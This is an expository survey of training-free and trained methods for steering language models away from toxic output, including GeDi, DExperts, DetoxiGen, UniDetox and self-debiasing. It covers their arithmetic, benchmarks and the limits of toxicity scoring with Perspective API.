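# Training-free and trained methods for steering language models away from harmful output

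## How output is steered, and what counts as training

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Its developers train it on enormous collections of writing, mostly from the web, that include insults and slurs. The trained model can reproduce these even after an innocent opening. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues gave five language models harmless half-sentences to finish, 25 times each. Depending on the model, between 44 and 60 percent of these openings led to at least one toxic ending.

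One remedy is to train the model further, on cleaner text or on human ratings. This changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Further training is expensive, can damage the model's existing knowledge, and requires access to the weights. Steering methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model, here called the steered model, generates text. Some add a control model, a separately trained model that scores, reweights or blocks the steered model's output. Others are called "training-free", a term researchers use to mean rather different things.

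### From logits to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, given everything written so far. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The decoding procedure picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, as Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) set out in *Plug and Play Language Models*.

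The same steering method can have a substantial effect at one sampling temperature and almost none at another, which may explain why two papers disagree about it. For example, if three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.1, the leading token's probability is more than 0.999. If a steering method subtracts 0.5 from that token's logit because the token looks risky, its probability drops to 0.55 at temperature 1 but is still 0.99 at temperature 0.1.

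*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) lists six common decoding procedures. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. The other four draw the next token at random from the full probability distribution, from the distribution adjusted by a chosen temperature, from the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling), or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some share such as 0.9 (nucleus sampling). Beam search became standard in machine translation, according to the survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020). In open-ended writing, however, the experiments in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that beam search produces bland or repetitive text, and that nucleus sampling gives better results by excluding the least probable tokens.

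Steering is difficult in large part because decoding chooses one token at a time, while toxicity is mostly a property of whole sentences. A method must either estimate from a partial sentence whether the full sentence will be toxic, or wait until the sentence is complete and waste the computation if it has to be discarded.

### Where one can intervene

An operator can change the prompt by adding instructions or worked examples. TIDE (Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings), a 2026 method, instead shifts the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens and repeats this until the answer gets a low toxicity score.

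Other methods change the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way from text to logits. One is PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model), by Dathathri and colleagues. At each token, an attribute model estimates how likely the text is to have some wanted property. PPLM computes which direction to move the stored activations of earlier tokens to raise that estimate, takes three to ten small steps that way, and recomputes the logits. Two further terms keep the result close to the unsteered model's probabilities, because otherwise the text drifts into nonsense that the attribute model scores highly. Adding one fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the activations takes less computation.

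Many methods adjust the next-token probabilities. DExperts and GeDi reweight them using the predictions of small trained language models. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) uses a reward model, which is trained to score text for a desired property, and SASA uses a linear classifier on the steered model's internal representations. Self-debiasing compares the steered model's ordinary predictions with those it makes after a prompt describing toxic text. Value-filtered decoding uses a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, to estimate how safe the finished answer will be, so that the method can avoid intervening when nothing is wrong.

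The mathematics behind much of this is easiest to see in GenARM, which Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) describe in *GenARM*. Suppose one wants answers with a high reward r, but with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the steered model's own distribution. The best compromise gives each complete answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to p_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). An ordinary reward model scores only complete answers, so this formula does not yet tell the decoder which token to pick next. Earlier methods applied such reward models to fragments, for which nobody had trained them, or completed the answer once for every candidate token, at great cost. Xu and colleagues train a reward model in the form of a language model, whose reward is a sum of log-probabilities, one per token. The next token then follows from

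p(next) ∝ p_base(next) · p_r(next)^(1/β)

where p_r comes from the reward model and a smaller β means stronger steering. Strictly this is an approximation, because the formula for whole answers normalises once and the decoder normalises at every token.

Search can also steer text while it is being generated. LLMSafeGuard, for example, discards partial candidates that resemble stored harmful examples. An operator can also wait for the finished answer, then block it with a safety classifier or have a second model rewrite it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained models with 2 to 13 billion parameters to take a question and an answer and write a corrected answer. Such a model needs no access to the steered model's internals, so it also works on models that a company offers only through an online interface. Methods that adjust logits or activations usually don't work on those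 models.

### Four questions inside one word

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines training-free alignment as alignment "without requiring post-training of the LLM to be aligned". This definition rules out further training only for the model being steered, so the survey includes GenARM and Aligner, each of which trains a separate model. Xu and colleagues trained GenARM's model on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. For Aligner, Ji and colleagues assembled a dataset of 50,000 items, for which GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised the original answers.

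Pan and colleagues' definition deliberately includes Aligner, even though they write that it trains a separate model. But among the advantages they claim for the whole class are that it avoids training overhead and needs less labelled data, and Aligner has neither advantage. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the steered model may have needed fine-tuning beforehand to respond to these techniques at all.

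Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) apply a stricter test in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, which introduces TIDE. Their comparison table records separately whether each of fourteen methods uses retraining, gradients at inference, hand-written prompts or learned auxiliary components. They count reward models, classifiers and learned subspaces among the learned components. DExperts, GeDi, RAD and SASA all have a learned component by this test, but the table lists PPLM as having none.

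That entry does not match the original paper. Dathathri and colleagues used the version of PPLM with no trained parameters, which follows a hand-picked word list, to steer topics. But to reduce toxicity, they trained a single-layer classifier on labelled comments from a competition run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Such a classifier has only about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the language model. Saglam and Kalogerias themselves cite PPLM among the methods that use auxiliary modules in their review of earlier work.

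TIDE passes their test because it calls a trained classifier without fitting one. It is therefore clearer to ask separately whether the steered model's weights change, whether someone fits a new component, whether the method needs labelled examples, and whether it calls an off-the-shelf scorer (a classifier that somebody else trained) while it generates. From here on, "training-free" describes methods that fit no new component, which is the most useful sense of the label.

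| Method | Steered model's weights change? | New component fitted? | Labelled examples needed? | Off-the-shelf scorer called while generating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text (for contrast) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DExperts | No | Small language models | Yes | No |
| GeDi | No | Small language model | Yes | No |
| Self-debiasing | No | No | No | No |
| RAD | No | Reward model | Yes | No |
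| SASA | No | Linear classifier | Yes | No |
| LLMSafeGuard | No | No | Yes, stored harmful examples | No toxicity scorer, but a general similarity model |
| TIDE | No | No | No | Yes |
| Value-filtered decoding | No | Probe | Yes | No |
| Activation steering | No | A direction, often a simple average difference | Usually | No |
| Deployed safety classifiers | No | Classifier | Yes | If the operator adopts someone else's |

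Activation steering is a borderline case because computing an average difference produces a new component from examples but involves no optimisation. Pan and colleagues count such methods as training-free, since the steered model gets no further training, while Saglam and Kalogerias count comparable ones as learned. Self-debiasing is the only method with "no" in every column, though it still depends on what the steered model learned about toxic language during its original training.

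### The test prompts and the scorer

Gehman and colleagues built the RealToxicityPrompts test set from sentences on English web pages linked from Reddit. They scored the sentences for toxicity and drew 25,000 from each of four equal score ranges so that toxic text would not be rare. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts are toxic.

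The "challenging" subset consists of 1,225 prompts for which each of the five unsteered models produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.9. For 327 prompts, all the steered variants did the same. Many of these prompts are already toxic, while others break off after an opening quotation mark or in the middle of a stock phrase. Saglam and Kalogerias, who use the subset, count 1,199 prompts in it. Because the prompts were selected for these failures, the subset is a stress test and does not show how often an ordinary user would meet toxic text.

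The scores come from Perspective API, Jigsaw's free online classifier. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The API also gives separate scores for threats, insults, profanity and identity attacks, among others. Since the definition is about rudeness, calm and polite instructions for a crime could well get a low score.

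Gehman and colleagues treat a Perspective API score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text. If only 2 percent of texts were toxic, a score of 0.9 would, by Bayes' rule, correspond to a probability of about 16 percent.

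Perspective also agrees less with people on machine-written text, where agreement matters most. RealToxicityPrompts reports that three of its authors judged 100 human-written documents and agreed with Perspective on 88 percent. On 100 texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, agreement was 80 percent, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88 percent figure to support their 0.5 threshold, although they apply the threshold to machine-written text.

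Hartmann and colleagues also object that researchers have used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the resulting models, so a model that reproduces Perspective's labeling errors is graded as correct. Jigsaw has also changed the classifier over time, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. Nobody will be able to rerun these scores after December 31, 2026, when the service closes without migration support, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

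### Measuring toxicity, cost, quality and generalisation

Two toxicity measures recur. Average maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among several continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher.

Both numbers depend on how many continuations are drawn per prompt. If each continuation had an independent 5 percent chance of being toxic, the toxic rate would be 14 percent with three draws and 72 percent with 25. Gehman and colleagues drew 25, while Saglam and Kalogerias drew three at a low temperature, so their figures can't be compared directly. The same problem affects comparisons within Gehman and colleagues' paper. It reports a toxic rate on toxic prompts of 0.49 for PPLM, 0.59 for further pretraining and 0.88 for plain GPT-2, but PPLM's rate is based on only 10 continuations per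 prompt, which tends to lower it.

Methods can be compared on three grounds, the first being the resources they use. Some are used once, to collect data and fit a component, and others are used for every answer, as running time and as memory for any extra model. Ji and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model directly on preference data takes 11.25 times the training resources of their 7-billion-parameter Aligner, but Aligner has to write a second answer every time. PPLM needs almost no training, but in tests by Gehman and colleagues it took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone. An extra second per answer adds up to about 278 hours over a million answers, so a method that saves on training can easily use more resources overall.

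The usual measure of quality is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a reference model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 4 means that the reference model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from. Lower perplexity is taken to mean more fluent text, but repetitive text can also have very low perplexity. The result also depends on the reference model. When Saglam and Kalogerias used Qwen3-14B as the reference for every model, instead of a larger model from the same family, perplexity rose by 23 to 58 percent for the three models from families other than Qwen. Perplexity also may not reflect a loss of quality that people notice. In one of the PPLM experiments, on steering sentiment, it hardly changed (42.1 before steering, 41.8 after), while human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

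Steering can also damage chat models by causing over-refusal, where the model withholds or alters a harmless answer. Pan and colleagues measure over-refusal as the share of benign questions whose answers contain typical refusal phrases. This keyword matching takes little compute, but it can miss an answer that politely avoids the question.

Generalisation covers new prompts, new kinds of harm and new steered models. Ji and colleagues tested one trained Aligner on 11 models, and harmlessness improved on all of them, but helpfulness did not always improve. On one set of harmful questions, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner lowered Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 6.6 percent. Many older methods have had no comparable test. Saglam and Kalogerias ran DExperts, GeDi and two activation-based methods only on GPT-2, because their implementations were too closely tied to that model. They ran only RAD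 and SASA on newer models as well.

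## DExperts and GeDi: small trained models that reweight the next word

GeDi (Generative Discriminator), which Salesforce researchers released in 2020, and DExperts (Decoding-time Experts), which followed in 2021, are two early methods that use small trained language models to raise or lower the probability of each possible next token. Their toxicity scores are outdated because they were measured on GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 models with old versions of Perspective API. Later researchers have still used their arithmetic for adjusting probabilities, with less training and on larger models.

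PPLM, the leading method at the time, is very slow. Each small adjustment to the stored activations needs a forward pass through the steered model to get the classifier's estimate and a backward pass to find the direction that improves it. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021) calculate in *GeDi* that ten such steps add about 20 times the ordinary computation for the first token, and more as the text grows.

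PPLM's early results were also uneven. Dathathri and colleagues found that it cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6 to 4.6 percent on prompts that an attack algorithm had optimised to provoke racist text. They also tested three ordinary prompts, each just the name of an ethnic or religious group. The share fell from 10 to 6 percent on one and from 12 to 4 percent on another, but rose from 8 to 10 percent on the third.

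### GeDi: Bayes' rule for every candidate at once

An ordinary toxicity classifier gives a text one score. Using it to choose the next token would mean appending each candidate to the text and scoring the result, which would take about 50,000 classifier runs per step with GPT-2's vocabulary.

Krause and colleagues avoid this with a class-conditional language model, which predicts the next token from the text so far and a label. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on comments that Jigsaw's annotators had labelled, with a code for "clean" or "dirty" in front of each comment. After the "dirty" code, the model predicts how a toxic comment would continue.

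Bayes' rule turns these predictions into a classifier. The training data held equally many clean and dirty comments, so the prior probabilities of the two labels cancel:

P(clean | x_1…x_t) = P(x_1…x_t | clean) / [P(x_1…x_t | clean) + P(x_1…x_t | dirty)]

The probability that the text is toxic is one minus this. Each term on the right is a product of next-token probabilities, and every factor except the one for the candidate x_t is known from previous steps. A language model computes that last factor for its whole vocabulary in a single forward pass, so two passes, one per code, are enough to classify every candidate.

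Krause and colleagues illustrate this with sentiment and a model trained on film reviews. Suppose the text so far is "The party was". If "amazing" has a probability of 0.09 after the "positive" code and 0.01 after the "negative" code, Bayes' rule gives 0.09 / 0.10, or 0.9, for positive. "Cinematic" has a probability of 0.2 after both codes, because film reviewers of every opinion use it, so it gets 0.5 and isn't pushed in either direction. The subject matter of the training data therefore cancels out. Human raters found that 61 percent of the texts resembled film reviews when the class-conditional model continued passages from books on its own, compared with fewer than 5 percent when it only steered GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

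Over a long text the products drift apart, and the estimate ends up near 0 or 1 whichever token comes next. GeDi therefore takes the t-th root of each product before comparing them, and then reweights the steered model's predictions:

p(next) ∝ p_steered(next) · P(clean | text + next)^ω

For GPT-2, Krause and colleagues set ω to 30. This large exponent offsets the root, which flattens the differences between candidates. At the twentieth token, after 19 neutral ones, two candidates that would have scored 0.9 and 0.1 without the root score only about 0.53 and 0.47. Raising these scores to the power of 30 makes the first 27 times as large as the second.

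GeDi also discards the candidates with the lowest clean scores, keeping enough of the rest to hold at least a fifth of the reweighted probability. A separate classifier flagged 8 percent of the texts as toxic when GeDi used both steps, 13 percent with reweighting alone, and 24 percent with discarding alone. Perplexity was about the same in all three cases.

GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. GeDi was about 33 times faster than PPLM and 58 percent slower than no steering. Training a smaller GeDi model took less than a day on one GPU. GeDi's speed when generating text made it a natural baseline, and LLMSafeGuard was later timed against it.

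For a test with human raters, Krause and colleagues picked 100 prompts that were not toxic themselves but tended to produce toxic continuations. With nucleus sampling, GeDi cut the share of toxic texts from 49 to 16 percent, while PPLM cut it to 30 percent. GeDi barely changed fluency, which went from 4.10 to 4.07 out of 5. With greedy decoding, the two methods performed about equally, at 27 and 28 percent, so GeDi's main advantage there is speed.

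GeDi reduced toxicity much less when the prompt was itself toxic. Krause and colleagues drew ten continuations per prompt and scored them with Perspective API. The toxic rate fell from 25 to 4 percent for harmless prompts, but only from 98 to 89 percent for toxic ones.

### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, leave out the classification step. They fine-tune one small language model, the expert, on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. At each step all three models read the same text, and the decoder combines their logits:

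z_new = z + α (z_expert − z_anti)

Here z is the steered model's logit for a token and α sets the strength of the steering. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the steered model's prediction by (p_expert / p_anti)^α and rescales. If the two small models assign a token the same probability, the factor is 1 and the token's weight is unchanged before rescaling.

Suppose there are only two candidates, one toxic and one clean, and α is 2:

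| | Toxic token | Clean token |
|---|---|---|
| Steered model's logit | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Expert's logit | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Anti-expert's logit | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Combined logit | 2.0 + 2 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −1.0 | 1.5 + 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 3.5 |
| Probability before steering | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Probability after steering | 0.01 | 0.99 |

One can also use the steered model in place of the expert, so that only toxic training data is needed. The combined logits are then 3 × 2.0 − 2 × 2.0 = 2.0 for the toxic token and 3 × 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.5 for the other, and the toxic token still has a probability of 0.18. The contrast is weaker because the steered model itself gives the toxic token the higher logit.

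Before combining the models' predictions, DExperts limits the candidates to the steered model's nucleus (here, the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability). The small models can therefore reorder plausible tokens but can't introduce strange ones, and they can't help if every plausible token is bad.

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 of the prompts because it was so slow.

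| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.19 |
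| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

DExperts had the lowest toxicity but took two to three and a half times as long to run as GPT-2 alone. Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the contrast between the two experts. When Liu and colleagues generated text with only the large non-toxic expert, the toxic rate was still 0.464.

The rows for rival methods should be read with some caution. PPLM barely changes the toxic rate here, but Krause and colleagues used the same step size and number of steps on GPT-2 XL and saw the rate fall from 25 to 15 percent. GeDi's perplexity of 60 is also surprising given the good fluency ratings in its own paper. Liu and colleagues ran GeDi with a stronger penalty on repeated words than Krause and colleagues had used for sampling, which may have made its wording more unusual.

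Because classifiers make mistakes, Liu and colleagues also asked human raters to compare pairs of continuations from 120 of the prompts. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10 percent more often than they judged it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent. This difference is smaller than the fall in the toxic rate from 52 to 13 percent, but that rate is based on the worst of 25 continuations for each prompt, while the raters saw single continuations. If continuations were independent, a toxic rate of 52 percent over 25 continuations would mean that only about 3 percent of single texts were toxic, so most pairs would have differed little in toxicity.

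Training time depends on the amount of data. On one GPU, the small pair of experts took about three hours to train and the large pair about 16, mostly for the non-toxic expert. With about 650 comments and three minutes of fine-tuning, DExperts lowered toxicity to about GeDi's level. An operator with an unusual definition of harm could therefore build a usable anti-expert from a small set of examples.

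### Small experts and much larger models

Small experts are most useful if they can steer a model that is too large to fine-tune. The GPT-2 experiments are only a weak test of this, since even the smallest experts (124 million parameters) are about a sixth of the size of the steered model. Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's API, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. This reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

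*DExperts* presents this experiment as smaller experts steering GPT-3, but OpenAI never published the size of Ada, the GPT-3 model being steered. EleutherAI's *gpt3 model sizes* compares benchmark scores and finds that Ada performs like a model with about 350 million parameters, less than half the size of the large experts. The experiment still shows that DExperts can work without access to the steered model's weights.

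GeDi offers better evidence that a small model can steer a much larger one. Krause and colleagues used their 345-million-parameter model to steer GPT-3 Davinci, which is about 500 times larger at 175 billion parameters. On the 100 difficult prompts, the share of texts that raters called toxic fell from 57 to 21 percent, while fluency fell only from 4.32 to 4.23.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the DExperts formula in a similar way. It used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the expert and the same model before chat training as the anti-expert, with α equal to 1. The difference between their next-word scores steered the untuned Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. On ToxiGen, a test built from hateful statements about minority groups, toxic outputs fell from 70.4 to 0.1 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 67.4 percent to zero for the 70-billion-parameter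 model.

This needed no new training only because Meta had already trained the chat model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings. The expert also scores zero on ToxiGen by itself, so a harder test is whether the large model keeps its abilities. The steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 32.0 percent of arithmetic word problems, compared with 23.0 percent for the expert alone, 9.6 percent for the untuned large model, and 51.8 percent for Meta's own chat version of the large model.

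### DetoxiGen: training only a soft prompt

DExperts keeps two extra language models in memory. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a soft prompt, a series of trainable vectors placed before the text as if they were tokens. With this prompt, the steered model acts as its own anti-expert. The method, DetoxiGen, learns 100 vectors from the 160,000 toxic comments and keeps the steered model's weights frozen. For GPT-2 Large, this adds 128,000 parameters, under 0.02 percent of the model.

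At each step the model runs once with the soft prompt and once without, and DetoxiGen combines probabilities instead of logits:

p_new = p + α (p − p_toxic)

The method sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. Niu and colleagues chose α = 5 because stronger steering brought little further benefit. At that setting, p_new is negative whenever p_toxic is more than 1.2 times p, so the method removes every token that the soft prompt makes over 20% more likely, whereas DExperts only makes such tokens less likely.

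On GPT-2 Large, DetoxiGen reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.254 and a toxic rate of 0.115, with a perplexity of 27.5. Its toxic rate is almost the same as that of DExperts with small experts, but it improves more clearly on fluency.

Niu and colleagues also paired steered models with soft-prompted models of other sizes. Pairs of the same size worked best, and the benefit shrank as the difference in size grew. Small experts still work in DExperts because it subtracts one small model from another, which largely cancels the effects of their small size. DetoxiGen subtracts the toxic model from the steered model directly, so differences caused by their sizes also affect the output. The best version of DetoxiGen therefore saves memory but needs two passes through the full steered model for every token.

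The comparison with older methods is also questionable because Niu and colleagues seem to have copied the baseline scores in the DetoxiGen paper, which all match the 2021 DExperts table to the last digit. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, had already warned against reusing old scores, because Jigsaw keeps retraining Perspective API, the toxicity scorer. When they rescored the models on an established leaderboard with a newer version, the ranking changed.

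Scores copied from earlier papers can mislead when they are compared with a new baseline. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists the 2021 results beside a new measurement of unsteered GPT-2 Large, whose average maximum toxicity is now 0.385 instead of 0.527. Against this new baseline, PPLM, at 0.520, appears to make the model more toxic, and the improvement from DExperts falls from 40 to 18 percent. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided the problem in 2026 by running GeDi and DExperts again for their comparison with TIDE.

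### UniDetox and the cost of changing models

The DExperts formula adds logits token by token, so all the models involved must share a vocabulary. An anti-expert built on GPT-2 can't directly steer Llama-2 because Llama-2 splits text into different tokens. Another obstacle is the shortage of good multilingual experts, which *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls a bottleneck for this approach.

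*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) avoids the vocabulary problem by using the contrast between a normal and a toxic model only once, to generate training text. Lu and colleagues made the toxic model by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They then sampled 640 short texts, favouring tokens to which the original model gave a higher probability than the toxic one did, and fine-tuned other models on these texts. UniDetox changes the weights of the model it detoxifies, so it is not a steering method in the sense used here, but it is a useful test of how well DExperts transfers to other models.

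The texts are mostly ordinary prose about news, sport or games, so it is not obvious why they should help. Lu and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Let θ be the original model's weights and θ_toxic those of the toxic version. For a text x, a first-order approximation gives

log p(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ (θ − θ_toxic) · ∇ log p(x)

The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on x moves the weights, so training on a text with a high score on the left pushes the model away from its toxic version. The argument strictly applies only to GPT-2 XL, and experiments are needed to find out whether the same texts help other models.

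Lu and colleagues limited the hate speech examples to statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They tested the models on ToxiGen prompts about the same topics (in-domain) and about people with disabilities (out-of-domain), and scored the outputs with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. With the stronger of two training settings, the in-domain toxic rate fell from 0.78 to 0.28 for OPT-6.7B, from 0.60 to 0.33 for Falcon-7B and from 0.58 to 0.29 for Llama-2-7B. The out-of-domain results appear below, beside accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

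| Model | Toxic rate, original | With DExperts | After UniDetox | MMLU, original | With DExperts | After UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 34.4% | 35.4% | 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 39.3% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 41.7% | 39.7% | 36.3% |

Both methods also work for a group that was absent from the toxic training data. In Lu and colleagues' results for Falcon-7B, DExperts does slightly better than UniDetox, both on that group and in-domain (0.30 against 0.33 in-domain), although they write that UniDetox gives the best detoxification on all three models. They also tested DExperts without its non-toxic expert, which was the weaker variant in the 2021 paper.

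UniDetox does more damage to the model's abilities. It lowers Llama-2's MMLU score from 41.7 to 36.3 percent. Random guessing yields 25 percent, so the drop removes about a third of the model's margin over chance. The variety of the model's wording also falls sharply. The gentler training setting preserves variety, but it barely reduces Llama-2's toxicity (0.58 to 0.55 in-domain) and still lowers its MMLU score by more than four points. On the chat version of Llama-2, the gentler setting raised the in-domain toxic rate from 0.39 to 0.44.

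UniDetox has a practical advantage because its 640 texts and training settings, chosen for GPT-2 XL, could be reused unchanged for the other models. DExperts and two similar methods needed a new toxic model or module for each one. Preparing toxic versions of all four models for DExperts took 23.5 GPU hours, compared with 4.4 for UniDetox's toxic model and fine-tuning combined. DExperts could have taken fewer GPU hours where a model family includes small models, as OPT does, because a small anti-expert with the right vocabulary may be enough.

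DExperts also needed a different strength setting for each model. At a strength of 1.8, perplexity rose to 69.3 on GPT-2 XL but only to 25.9 on OPT-6.7B. Lu and colleagues limited how much each method could raise perplexity, and under that limit the best strength was 0.1 for GPT-2 XL and between 1.5 and 1.8 for the larger models. Copying the setting from one model to another could produce garbled text or almost no steering.

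*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same contrast still earlier, to the training data. A small toxic model helps a larger one rewrite hateful passages while keeping as much of their meaning as possible, and the cleaned text is then used for fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL, the toxic rate fell from 0.42 to 0.18. However, Shao and colleagues use Detoxify both to choose among candidate rewrites and to grade the finished models, so some of the improvement may reflect toxicity that the classifier misses.

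## Self-debiasing: using the model's own response to a toxic prompt

DExperts and related methods compare a model's predictions with those of a toxic model, which has to be trained. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) gets the toxic predictions from the steered model itself. The method introduces the text with a sentence that describes it as toxic. A model trained on web pages containing many insults will then usually give insulting words a higher probability, and the size of each word's increase indicates which words to suppress.

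### The calculation

At each step the steered model runs once on the text so far, x, and once on the same text after the words "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language:". Schick and colleagues adapted this description from Perspective API's own definition of toxicity. For every token w, the method subtracts the two probabilities:

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | description + x)

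If Δ(w) is negative, the description made the token more likely, and the method multiplies the token's ordinary probability by exp(λ · Δ(w)). It applies this factor only to those tokens, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The constant λ sets the strength of the steering.

Here is an example with λ = 50, in which the description makes only two tokens likelier:

| | Plain prompt | With description | Difference | Multiplier | Final probability |
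|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| Token B | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| All others together | 0.75 | 0.64 | positive | 1 | 0.86 |

Token A's probability falls almost to zero, while token B's falls by about a third. In the experiments, Schick and colleagues never let the multiplier fall below 0.01, because probabilities that round to zero make perplexity infinite. With that minimum, token A's probability would have been 0.0006.

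The penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio. If a rare slur's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the slur becomes ten times as likely, but its multiplier is exp(−0.45), or 0.64, so it is penalized less than token B, which became only 5 percent more likely. DExperts uses ratios and would suppress the slur much more. This weakness probably matters little with beam search, which Schick and colleagues used, because beam search seldom picks rare tokens. It could matter when the decoder samples at random.

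Schick and colleagues give three reasons for using subtraction rather than the simpler method of asking the model for text that is not toxic. Language models at the time handled negation badly, and subtraction makes it easy to suppress several kinds of harm at once. Most importantly, a text introduced as "not racist" is likely to have something to do with racism, so the instruction would affect every word. Subtraction changes less, since any two tokens that the description doesn't favour keep their relative probabilities.

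The method needs no training data and no second model in memory, but it needs a second pass through the steered model for every token. Each additional kind of harm requires another pass with its own description, and the method uses the lowest of the differences. Schick and colleagues suppressed six kinds at once, which takes seven passes per token instead of one.

### Results on GPT-2 XL

Schick and colleagues tested the method on the 1,225 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-2 XL continued each prompt with 20 tokens, and Perspective API scored the results.

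| Method | Toxic texts | Average over six kinds of harm | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| List of 403 banned words | 44.5% | 27.2% | not measured |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |

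The strongest setting halves the share of toxic texts and raises perplexity by 22 percent. This perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia articles, so it isn't comparable with the DExperts figures, which measure the fluency of generated text. Three human raters judged each text generated at λ = 100 for 100 of the prompts. They called 19.7 percent of the steered texts toxic, compared with 39.0 percent of the unsteered ones, and found the steered texts slightly more fluent (87.0 percent, against 83.3). The higher perplexity on Wikipedia therefore doesn't seem to have made the short continuations less fluent.

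The banned-word list does about as well as the weakest self-debiasing setting and needs no extra passes, but it blocks harmless uses of the words. Adding self-debiasing at λ = 10 to the list cut the toxic share further, to 36.5 percent.

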